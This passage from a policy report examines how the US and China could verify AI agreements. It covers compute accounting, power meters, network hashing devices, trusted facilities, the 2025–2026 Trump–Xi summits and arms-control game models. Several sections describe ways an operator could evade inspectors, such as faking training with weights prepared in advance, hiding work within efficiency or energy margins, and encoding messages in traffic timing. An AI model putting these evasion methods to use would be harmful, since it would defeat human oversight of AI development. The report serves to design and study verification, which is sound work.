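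The calculation also assumes that re-running a segment always exposes a violation. If it did so only half the time, the chance of catching a violation involving 300 segments would fall from 95 to 78 percent. An operator might, for instance, submit a program that appears to train a model but overwrites its weights with values prepared in advance. Inspectors could examine the program's structure and make such tricks harder by requiring a random order for the training data. But in reinforcement learning, which Moonshot used for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model can generate new data as it trains, so nobody can fix the order beforehand.

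The rounding differences between chips could also cause false alarms. If one honest segment in 1,000 failed to match, inspectors would get about one false alarm each time they re-ran 1 percent of a site's 100,000 segments. They would need to investigate a mismatch before accusing anyone.

### Accounting for the rest of the site's time

An operator could declare all its legitimate work accurately and still do other work in secret. To detect this, inspectors could compare the time that the chips were running with the time that the declared work needed:

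chip-hours needed = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × efficiency)

Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At 40 percent of peak speed, the run would need 6.9 million chip-hours, nearly the whole month. But if the operator's engineers had secretly reached 50 percent, the run would need only 5.6 million. The remaining 1.6 million would be enough for a hidden run of about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which would break the strictest of the proposed bans on large training runs. Inspectors could assume that every operator reaches 50 percent, but then an honest operator with less skilled engineers could not account for all its chip-hours.

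Power meters add some information, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much this helps against an operator who is trying to cheat. The difficulty is that the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. In simplified form, the limit on hidden work is

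hidden operations = (most energy the declared work could plausibly need − energy it really used) ÷ energy per hidden operation

For example, suppose the declared work could plausibly need anywhere from 100 to 150 units of energy. An operator who does it with 100 can use another 50 for hidden work without arousing suspicion. If each hidden operation takes half as much energy as a declared one, those 50 units are enough to double the total amount of computing.

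Kimpson and colleagues took measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips and expressed the possible hidden work as a share of what the chips could do at peak speed:

| Evidence | Hidden work that inspectors could not rule out |
|---|---|
| Power readings alone, worst case | 116 percent |
| Power readings alone, with a work schedule designed to match honest energy use | At least 41 percent |
| Power readings plus re-running and the tightest other restrictions | 5.9 percent |

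The worst case is above 100 percent because hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work. Training often runs at only about 40 percent of peak speed, so even at 41 percent an operator could hide roughly as much computing as the whole site would normally use for a training run.

If the same percentages held for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, a hidden run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about five weeks with 41 percent of the site's peak capacity and about eight months with 5.9 percent. Power readings are therefore weak evidence on their own but could be useful alongside re-running. They also depend on re-running, because the calculation assumes that the declared work took place, which a meter cannot confirm.

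### Recording the network traffic

Devices on the network cables could show what data the servers exchange. Baker and colleagues note that a link between servers can carry around 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so the devices would have to record only samples. Monitoring the links between individual chips would reveal more, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware.

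*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a device for the cables that connect a data center to the outside world, which would hash everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors would receive the hashes and could later demand the data behind any of them. An operator could train a model in secret, but would have trouble sending it out over the network, because the traffic would not match the declared work.

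An operator might hide messages in the timing of the traffic or in the technical labels on each data packet. The device would prevent this by evening out the timing and rewriting the labels. The inspectors might also cheat, so an optical splitter would let the operator see everything the device sends them. Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other, which would help because the United States and China already suspect each other's chips. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying a model out on a disk.

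Scher and Thiergart propose a simpler check for sites that only serve users. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run.

Training a model produces far more network traffic than running a chatbot. In ordinary training, groups of chips regularly exchange an adjustment for every parameter. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, that is 200 gigabytes per exchange. According to Cankaya and colleagues, a chatbot typically sends about 200 extra bytes with each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens is roughly 200 kilobytes, a million times less. Inspectors could enforce a limit on traffic without seeing any code, although training methods that need less communication would weaken it.

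### Monitoring built into the chips

Chips could also record their own work. Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to run safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic. Harack and colleagues consider it one of two promising ways to monitor data centers, partly because the hardware already exists. The other is recording network traffic.

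Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined government. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security features of this kind in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Relying on chips to report on themselves would pose an additional problem for the United States and China, since Washington would have to trust Huawei's chips and Beijing would have to trust Nvidia's. Separate monitoring devices avoid much of this problem because the two countries could design them together, keep them simple and take apart random samples.

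### A facility that both sides trust

The re-running must happen somewhere the inspectors can trust the results and the operator can trust that its secrets will not leak. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the inspecting country supplies and runs the computers, while the inspected country controls the area around them. Its guards block radio signals, watch the cables and search people on their way out.

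The facility could be fairly small. One with 1 percent of the capacity of Huawei's Inner Mongolia site would cost about $64 million at the same price per chip, not including any special security.

American inspectors would want to use the same Huawei chips to reproduce Chinese work closely, but those chips might have hidden functions that falsify the results. The inspectors could instead ask the operator to convert its program to run on American chips, then compare the two results. Simulating a Huawei chip on trusted hardware would be more exact but might take 10,000 times as much computing.

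Harack and colleagues propose that the two governments build and guard a neutral facility together. Scher and Thiergart call shared computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order." The governments would also have to agree on where to put the facility, since the host might be able to seize it if the agreement collapsed.

### Which promises inspectors could check

If the whole system worked, it would make several promises checkable at declared sites:

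| Promise | How inspectors would check it | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| No training run exceeds a compute threshold | Add up the declared operations and account for the chips' time | Runs small enough to fit within the margin of error |
| A site only serves users | Limit its network connections or re-run samples of its work | Small training runs |
| A company does not train on certain data | Search the declared data and re-run samples of the training | Reworded copies and small amounts of data |
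| A company tests a named model before releasing it | Repeat the tests at the trusted facility | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |

Verifying promises about data and models depends on control of the hardware. A company's list of training data is weak evidence by itself, because the company could have trained on something else. The list becomes good evidence once inspectors have counted the chips, accounted for how the chips' time was used and re-run some of the work. Harack and colleagues focus on chips because they are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms. Two governments that wanted to verify a promise about data would therefore first have to agree on access to each other's chips.

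Inspections of declared sites would reveal nothing about undeclared ones, which governments would still have to find with satellites, sales records and spies. Inspections would also do little to verify a promise not to develop or use a better training method. Inspectors could examine the code that a company declares, but the company could keep the new method in a small file and test it on a few chips. Inspectors also could not stop engineers from taking what they know to another project.

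However, employees might report violations. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest that staff regularly visit an office the inspectors control, each time for the same length of time, so that employers cannot tell who has reported something. But a government could limit a secret project to a few loyal people, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

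### Keeping the evidence separate from the secrets

The transparency–security trade-off applies to every part of this system. Daley argues that better analysis makes it worse, because software that finds violations can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records. For example, a series of compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. An inspector could also store the data and analyze it years later with better AI, so the inspected country would have to consider what future systems might find.

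Daley expects this to create a vicious circle. A country that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which raises doubts about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use those doubts to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. He therefore wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected country check what the inspectors collected and kept. The INF Treaty's X-ray scanner similarly measured part of a missile without opening the container.

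The designers would guard against model theft by letting very little information out of the trusted facility. If the facility reported one yes-or-no result for each of 1,000 segments, the results would take up 125 bytes, far too little to hold a model with trillions of parameters. Baker and colleagues add that the inspected country could review the inspectors' program in advance, or limit what the program can do with the model.

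This is a strong answer to concerns about stolen models but a weaker one to concerns about military or industrial secrets, because those can be very short. A single yes-or-no answer could reveal whether a company had trained a model on weapons data. If inspectors kept their tests secret to prevent the operator from preparing for them, the operator would find it harder to tell what a "no" meant. Hashes hide the content of network traffic, but the number of hashes might still show how busy the site was.

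There is little data on how much information such systems would leak. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he does not think it shows that a whole inspection system could keep secrets from a hostile government.

Harack and colleagues advise governments to reduce the risk at sites that mix commercial and military work by keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military equipment. They also suggest research into data centers built in containers, which inspectors could verify before an army moved them to a secret location. Exempting military sites would be simpler, but it would allow a government to cheat there.

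### How soon the methods could be ready

The three groups agree that governments could start with simple measures, but they differ on how soon the rest could follow. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while most other methods need years of research. They estimate that engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring processor in less than two years, then add it to existing chips.

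Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They think some separate monitoring devices might take only several months to design, build and install. Baker and colleagues would rely first on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They expect a cheater could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

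Nobody has a reliable estimate of the total cost. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration of their network device in a few months. Equipping every large data center would be a much bigger job, because the most precise monitoring might need a sensor for each of millions of chips. Much of the testing so far has been far smaller. For example, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current supplied to an H200 chip.

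Daley points out that scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. He thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of joint testing, which could begin before governments negotiate.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments that wanted an agreement sooner could make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Inspectors could, for instance, read code and records at the data center. But they would see many of the secrets that the hashes and the trusted facility are meant to protect.

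## What the Trump–Xi summits of 2025 and 2026 exchanged

The two governments have so far not agreed to any inspections like these. Trump and Xi met four times between October 2025 and November 2026, and most of what they exchanged concerned ordinary trade in goods such as soybeans, aircraft, coal and metals. On AI, they agreed to talk, to warn each other about serious incidents and, according to Washington, to keep humans involved in military decisions.

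### The truce of late 2025

On October 9, 2025, China announced its strictest controls yet on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. The controls covered products with even a trace of Chinese content. Baskaran thought they would give Beijing more leverage at the coming meeting (*China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, 2025). Three weeks later, Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed on a truce.

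The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the terms. China would suspend the new controls and issue general licenses, which cover many shipments at once, for rare earths and several other minerals. It would buy 12 million metric tons of American soybeans by the end of the year and 25 million in each of the next three years. It would also stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl. In return, the United States would cut its fentanyl-related tariffs by 10 percentage points and leave other tariff increases suspended until November 10, 2026. It would also suspend for one year a rule that extended its export controls to affiliates of certain restricted companies.

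In the truce, Washington eased a technology export control in exchange for Beijing easing its restrictions on mineral exports. Neither side needed inspectors, because Beijing could read the American regulations and American companies would notice whether the minerals arrived.

The two governments described the mineral concession differently. The White House said the general licenses meant the "de facto removal" of controls China had imposed since 2023. China's commerce ministry announced only a one-year suspension of the October measures. The Chinese controls would return automatically if the truce lapsed, according to Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026).

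### Beijing, May 2026

In May the two leaders created a Board of Investment and a Board of Trade, which manages trade in goods that neither country considers sensitive. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), China approved an initial purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft. It also promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products in both 2027 and 2028, and a smaller amount in the rest of 2026, on top of the soybeans. Despite the general licenses, American companies were still short of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and China agreed to "address" the shortages.

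The American fact sheet does not mention AI. China's foreign ministry announced on May 19 that the two governments would begin a dialogue on it. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the United States had issued no similar statement. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The two governments had held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but never scheduled a second after Trump returned to office.

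American officials also disagreed about whether the leaders had discussed chips. The US trade representative said export controls were not a major topic. Trump first told reporters the subject "didn't come up" and then said it did, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit in September produced the summits' first AI commitments that both governments put in writing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions, which both describe a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange is scheduled "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese version.

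The US and Chinese versions also use different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term. The Chinese version calls it AI.

The two governments' accounts differed more on trade. Both announced tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House also announced a Chinese promise to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. The White House added that the two sides were working to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels." Beijing's list of eight outcomes, which appears in Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026),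 includes the arrival of two pandas at the Atlanta zoo but does not mention coal or rare earths.

The leaders also extended the truce by two months.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

China formally extended its pause on the rare-earth controls on November 9, according to *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026). A week later the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The leaders still met in Shenzhen on November 19, but disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

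According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, and Xi called on them to ensure that AI "always remains under human control."

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned. Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks were still due and that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel. By December 5, neither government appeared to have announced a session or any results.

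Officials may have met without announcing it, or covered AI in other talks. The trade negotiators discussed AI just before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will probably have to settle the tariff cuts and decide what happens to the truce.

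### How each side could check the promises

| Promise | Which government announced it | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| China buys soybeans and coal | United States | Count the shipments |
| Both cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods | Both | Compare the rates that importers pay with the agreed lists |
| China restores rare-earth supplies | United States | Count the shipments, although the two sides announced no target |
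| China stops fentanyl chemicals | United States, while both reported joint arrests | Partly, from seizures and arrests |
| Both hold an AI dialogue | Both | Attend it |
| Both report AI incidents through a channel | Both | Test the channel, but not whether the other side reports everything |
| Humans stay involved in military decisions | United States | Neither side has named a method |

The trade promises are the easiest to check. Ten million metric tons of coal would fill about 130 ships carrying 75,000 tons each, and both countries keep port records. Scripps News' *US and China release $60 billion nonsensitive product lists for tariff cuts* (2026) reports that the governments have also published the lists of goods that qualify for tariff cuts. But these records cannot settle a dispute over what China promised. If China buys less coal than the White House announced, it can point out that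 its own statement did not include that figure.

The incident channel can be only partly verified. Either government can call the other to check that somebody answers. But if a Chinese model causes a serious accident inside a closed laboratory and Beijing doesn't report it, American officials may never find out. Neither government has said publicly which kinds of incident the channel covers, so even if an unreported accident became known, it might not prove that anyone had broken the agreement.

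### Rare earths: repeated deliveries instead of inspections

Two countries can enforce an exchange without inspectors if each can stop its own deliveries when the other's stop. Suppose that in every period each country delivers something that costs it *c* to give up and is worth *b* to the other. A country that takes a delivery without making its own gains *b* once, but then the exchange ends. If δ is the weight that a country gives to the next period, it does better by continuing when

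(b − c) ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c ÷ b

When *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, the exchange can last if δ is at least 0.4. The condition doesn't include a detection rate because a country always notices a missing delivery. But δ has to include the chance that the exchange will continue, so both sides have less reason to keep delivering if they expect the truce to end soon.

The exchange of rare earths for lower tariffs has roughly this form and has lasted more than a year. China kept its October controls suspended, and the United States did not restore the tariffs it had suspended. Neither government had to admit inspectors to a mine or factory.

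But the exchange has not given American companies a reliable supply. The White House announced the virtual end of Chinese controls in 2025, reported shortages in May 2026 and was still trying to restore normal shipments in September. American buyers knew what they had not received, but the published terms, unlike those for soybeans, gave no quantity, so China could issue licenses slowly and still say it was keeping its word. Washington could have raised tariffs in response, but it would have risked losing the shipments that were arriving.

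Retaliation over a separate dispute also interfered. On June 8, 2026, the United States expanded its list of Chinese companies that it links to China's military. Two weeks later, China restricted exports to ten American entities, including the rare-earth companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Only five weeks before those restrictions, the White House had announced that China would address American concerns about restrictions on rare-earth processing equipment. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* called the June restrictions largely symbolic for Chinese magnet exports, but warned that they could delay American rare-earth projects and raise their costs.

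An American official responded that the move confirmed that Chinese suppliers were unreliable, according to China Money Network's *China’s Export Restrictions on U.S. Rare Earth Companies Confirm ‘Unreliable Entity’ Assessment* (2026). Beijing used its control of supplies to answer an unrelated American measure, without having caught Washington cheating on the truce. The threat that discourages cheating can therefore also disrupt an exchange that both sides are honoring.

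### The statement on military AI

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He first applied the rule to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The narrower version might allow a drone to choose its own targets in a small battle. The Chinese account of the meeting includes only a general call by Xi for human control and doesn't mention military decisions.

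According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Verifying it would be very difficult. Inspectors would need to see how an army gives orders, which is among its most closely guarded secrets. Even if they found that an officer must approve each attack, the army could remove that step from the software after they left. The officer might also approve all of the software's recommendations within seconds, which would satisfy the rule without giving a human much control.

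Governments can still make such a promise if they would keep it anyway. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that neither country's restraint depended on the other's, because each thought the policy was sensible for its own reasons. This makes verification less important, but the same reasoning may not apply to weapons that react faster without a human, because an army that kept its promise could lose to one that broke it.

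### What the AI talks should cover

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in July 2026, want the AI dialogue to remain a modest exchange in which technical experts compare ways to test models and to reduce dangers such as the use of AI for hacking or biological weapons. The two governments would not trade concessions, so neither would have to verify anything. Red lines or limits on releasing models could come later, once regular contact had built some trust.

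They would keep export controls out of the talks and specifically reject giving China more powerful chips in exchange for restricting its open-weight models. They also want both governments to send the right people. In Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted toward politics and trade.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to produce agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Such limits would need some form of verification, and most methods researchers have proposed are still years away. McGuire also wants export controls to be stricter and to stay out of the talks, so the United States would have to offer limits on its own AI instead of more chips.

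One Chinese view, from Fudan University, is that chips are the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in AI talks. On the same view, Beijing might still refuse them on American terms, because Chinese companies that accepted the revenue share and the compulsory testing in the United States would in effect recognize Washington's authority over their supply chains. The companies would also worry that someone had tampered with the chips.

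If the talks exclude chips, Washington cannot offer the concession that Beijing could check most easily. Officially, though, Beijing has called the dialogue itself an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

### Other reasons for what the leaders agreed

Most of the specific promises are easy to check, but this is weak evidence that the leaders chose them for that reason. American farmers and manufacturers want export orders, and the Trump administration is trying to revive the coal industry, as *US China trade deal* (2026) notes. A trade deal would probably include soybeans, aircraft and coal even if the two governments trusted each other completely.

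Trump also had a reason unrelated to monitoring to avoid limits on AI. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Four meetings between the same two leaders are too few to tell these motives apart, and the governments may have made other promises in private.

Washington lowered its tariffs in return for China's promise about fentanyl chemicals, even though American officials can count only the shipments they seize. This is evidence against a strict rule that governments trade only what they can monitor. Washington could accept the uncertainty partly because it could raise the tariffs again if the drugs kept coming.

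H200 chips are easy to count, but the summit agreements apparently did not cover their sale. Bessent said after Shenzhen that China was ordering few of them because it wanted to build its own chip industry.

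## How the assets compare, and whether bargains lean toward hardware

Comparing the assets directly is another way to test whether monitoring decides what the two countries trade.

| Asset | What outsiders can see without permission | What they need access to see | What would probably stay hidden | Easier country to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Imports, company sales and the owners of about 78 percent of frontier AI chips | Output of Chinese factories, location of each chip | Smuggled chips | United States, where chip companies publish their sales |
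| Data centers | Most sites above 10 megawatts, with power estimates usually within a factor of 1.4 | Types of chips and what they compute | Small or disguised sites | United States, because of public permits |
| Electricity | Power plants and national totals | Meter readings at named sites | AI sites with their own generators | Similar for totals, United States for sites |
| Training data | Very little, apart from suspicious requests in a model provider's logs | Declared datasets and records of training | Extra copies and reworded text | China for copied outputs, because American providers keep the logs |
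| Models | What published models can do | Unreleased models | Models that a developer conceals, abilities that tests miss | China, because its leading developers publish more weights |

The figures for chip owners and for the smallest visible sites come from Koopmanschap and Barten. They think further research could trace most of the remaining chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could then contain at most about a million chips.

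American hardware is easier to monitor than Chinese hardware, while Chinese models are easier to test than American ones. This matters because a government needs to check only what it receives. Suppose Washington sold chips to Beijing in return for a promise that Chinese companies would not publish models above a certain level of hacking ability. Beijing could count the chips, and Washington could test every model Chinese companies published. But China would still be free to build such models without publishing them.

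Promises about unpublished models are harder to verify because inspectors have no standard measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with the INF Treaty, under which inspectors could tell some missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. Experts from both sides of the treaty could check the readings against an objective standard. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet offer evidence that all experts would accept.

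### Why states limit some technologies and not others

In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe tried to explain why states have limited some weapons but not others. Nearly every weapon has a civilian relative, so they compared technologies on two dimensions:

- **Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how engineers develop it, where armies deploy it and how quickly a civilian version can become a weapon.
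- **Integration** is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology may learn a great deal about matters outside the agreement.

When military and civilian uses look alike, a deal needs more monitoring. When the technology is in wide use, monitoring exposes more secrets. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 weapon technologies, some of which changed category over time, making 29 cases:

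| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognize** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Agreements relied on intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| **Military use is hard to recognize** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Agreements often needed intrusive inspections, which states could accept. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology after 1970. Only one agreement, on biological weapons. |

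They call the bottom right category the "dead zone" for arms control.

Vaynman and Volpe's account of missiles helps explain SALT I. In 1964 the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same rockets from the same sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from pads above ground, so American analysts could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe think this change contributed more to SALT I than better satellites did, although both happened before the agreement and their effects are hard to separate.

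Space technology moved in the opposite direction. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In the late 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, but failed to reach a deal. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but American officials thought they would reveal too much about military and commercial satellites.

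The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only five cases, and governments may have had other reasons to avoid limits. Vaynman and Volpe say technology is one influence among several.

### Where the AI assets fit

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they argue that inspectors would probably need to see a model's algorithms, training data and how its owner uses it. Neither country wants to share these secrets.

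Their study did not classify the other AI assets. It left out components such as microprocessors and enabling technologies such as electricity because these are not weapons in themselves. The table below applies their two tests more widely and shows which judgments are theirs and which are extensions.

| Asset | Is military use easy to recognize? | How wide is its use? | Whose placement |
|---|---|---|---|
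| Models | No | Very wide | Vaynman and Volpe: dead zone |
| Training data | No, the same text can train either kind of model | Wide | Extension: dead zone |
| Chips | No, the same chips can do both kinds of work | Very wide | Extension: dead zone |
| Data centers | Sometimes, from the owner or location | Wide | Extension, following Daley: between the dead zone and easier cases |
| Electricity | No | Universal | Extension: dead zone |

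Vaynman and Volpe expected most of the technologies they left out to meet both conditions for the dead zone, which supports the placements of chips and electricity. Daley compares a large computing cluster with a missile silo, which is easy to see, and with a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He thinks the cluster "sits uneasily between the cases" because it is a large industrial site but may do civilian and military work at the same time.

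By these two tests, chips and electricity do no better than models. Their advantage is that a treaty can limit the total regardless of use. An inspector counting 100,000 chips does not need to know whether the army or a hospital uses them. The drawback is that the limit also applies to hospitals. A promise to keep chips away from the army lacks this advantage, because inspectors would have to find out who uses each chip and for what.

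Vaynman and Volpe also doubt that anyone can control AI through its supply chain, noting that DeepSeek built competitive models despite American chip controls. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic, because so few companies can make advanced chips and their key parts. These views are compatible, since governments may be able to track chips well and still fail to hold back the models companies train on them.

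Technologies can move out of the dead zone, as missiles did. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading countries and companies form an "AI cartel" and agree to make military systems recognizable, for example with digital watermarks or separate hardware. This would help governments that want others to see what military systems they have. But a missing watermark wouldn't prove that a system is civilian, because its owner might have left the mark off.

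### How much detection a promise needs

The claim that bargains lean toward hardware can be put into numbers. Suppose Washington can get one of two concessions from Beijing. A limit on chips would be worth 10, and Washington would catch a breach with a probability of 0.9. A limit on models would be worth 15, but the probability is only 0.3. If Washington discounts each promise by the chance of catching a breach, then

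- chip limit: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- model limit: 15 × 0.3 = 4.5

Washington would choose the chip limit even though it cares more about models. The model limit would have to be worth 30 to compete.

In this calculation, a promise is worth nothing if a breach would go unnoticed. But a government may keep a promise because it fears discovery, even if discovery is unlikely. Suppose Beijing would gain 3 by cheating and lose 20 if exposed. It would then expect a net loss from cheating if the chance of exposure were above 3/20, or 0.15. At a chance of 0.3, Beijing would keep the limit on models, which would then be worth its full 15 to Washington. The chip limit would be worth 10, so Washington would now prefer the limit on models.

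In general,

chance of detection needed = gain from cheating ÷ cost of exposure

With the cost of exposure fixed at 20, the results are:

| Gain from cheating | Chance needed | Chip limit, 0.9 chance of detection | Model limit, 0.3 chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.15 | Holds | Holds |
| 6 | 0.30 | Holds | Barely holds |
| 12 | 0.60 | Holds | Fails |
| 19 | 0.95 | Fails | Fails |

Poor monitoring therefore rules out a deal only when cheating is valuable enough. A ban on one narrow ability could work even with weak monitoring, because a cheater would gain little advantage. A country that secretly broke a ban on all stronger models could gain much more, so weak monitoring might not be enough for that deal.

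How much the cheater would lose if caught matters just as much. If Washington could only threaten to stop selling H200s, which Chinese companies are buying in small numbers, Beijing might lose 5 instead of 20. The chance of detection would then have to be 0.6 to offset a gain of 3.

Exposure also has to bring a penalty. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) describes Soviet violations that brought little immediate punishment. The Soviet Union broke the SALT II agreement by developing the SS-25 missile and encrypting test data, and it broke the ABM Treaty with a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. Neither agreement collapsed, and the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty while the violations continued. Egel and Vaynman take this as evidence that arms control can survive cheating, but a potential cheater could also conclude that it might escape punishment. If it expects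 punishment for only half of the breaches that come to light, the chance of detection needed in the first example doubles, from 0.15 to 0.30.

### Why the required chance can change over time

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out a fuller example, in which two countries agree to pause the development of stronger AI models. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but falls back to 1 if the other side finds out in time and resumes development. With a detection chance q, cheating is no better than pausing when

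q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2 = 2.5

This gives a q of about 0.32, so a 32 percent chance of detection can deter cheating, even though a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Washington could accept those odds if it were confident that Beijing saw the payoffs the same way, but it would have little protection if it had misjudged Beijing's view.

Detection must also come early enough for the other country to respond. In Gan's example, the weaker country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Both countries' compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret project that starts later moves faster. A project started two years into the pause would need less than six months to catch up, so monitors would have to work more than twice as fast as at the start.

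Monitoring eventually costs more than the pause is worth, which happens after about 19 months in the example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. The costs also leave out any secrets that monitoring exposes, which would make an agreement harder to sustain.

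In this example, if compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only about 11 months. Limiting compute growth could therefore give monitors more time to catch a breach of a limit on models. Selling large numbers of chips to China could leave them less time. If the weaker country had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and the agreement could never hold at Gan's baseline monitoring cost. An offset that traded American chips for Chinese restraint on models could therefore make that restraint harder to enforce.

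### Who would gain from deals about hardware

If bargains favored assets that governments can count, the United States would face the most pressure to give up chips, which it has in abundance and China can test on arrival.

A modest chip sale could matter much more to China than to the United States. A million H100-equivalents would be about 4 percent of Nvidia's expected output for 2026, but would add more than a third to the compute that ChinaTalk estimates is available to China. Such differences usually help negotiators, because one side can give up little while the other gains a lot, but they are also why critics object. Burnham (2025), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, called the decision to sell H200s a concession that would set a harmful precedent for later negotiations.

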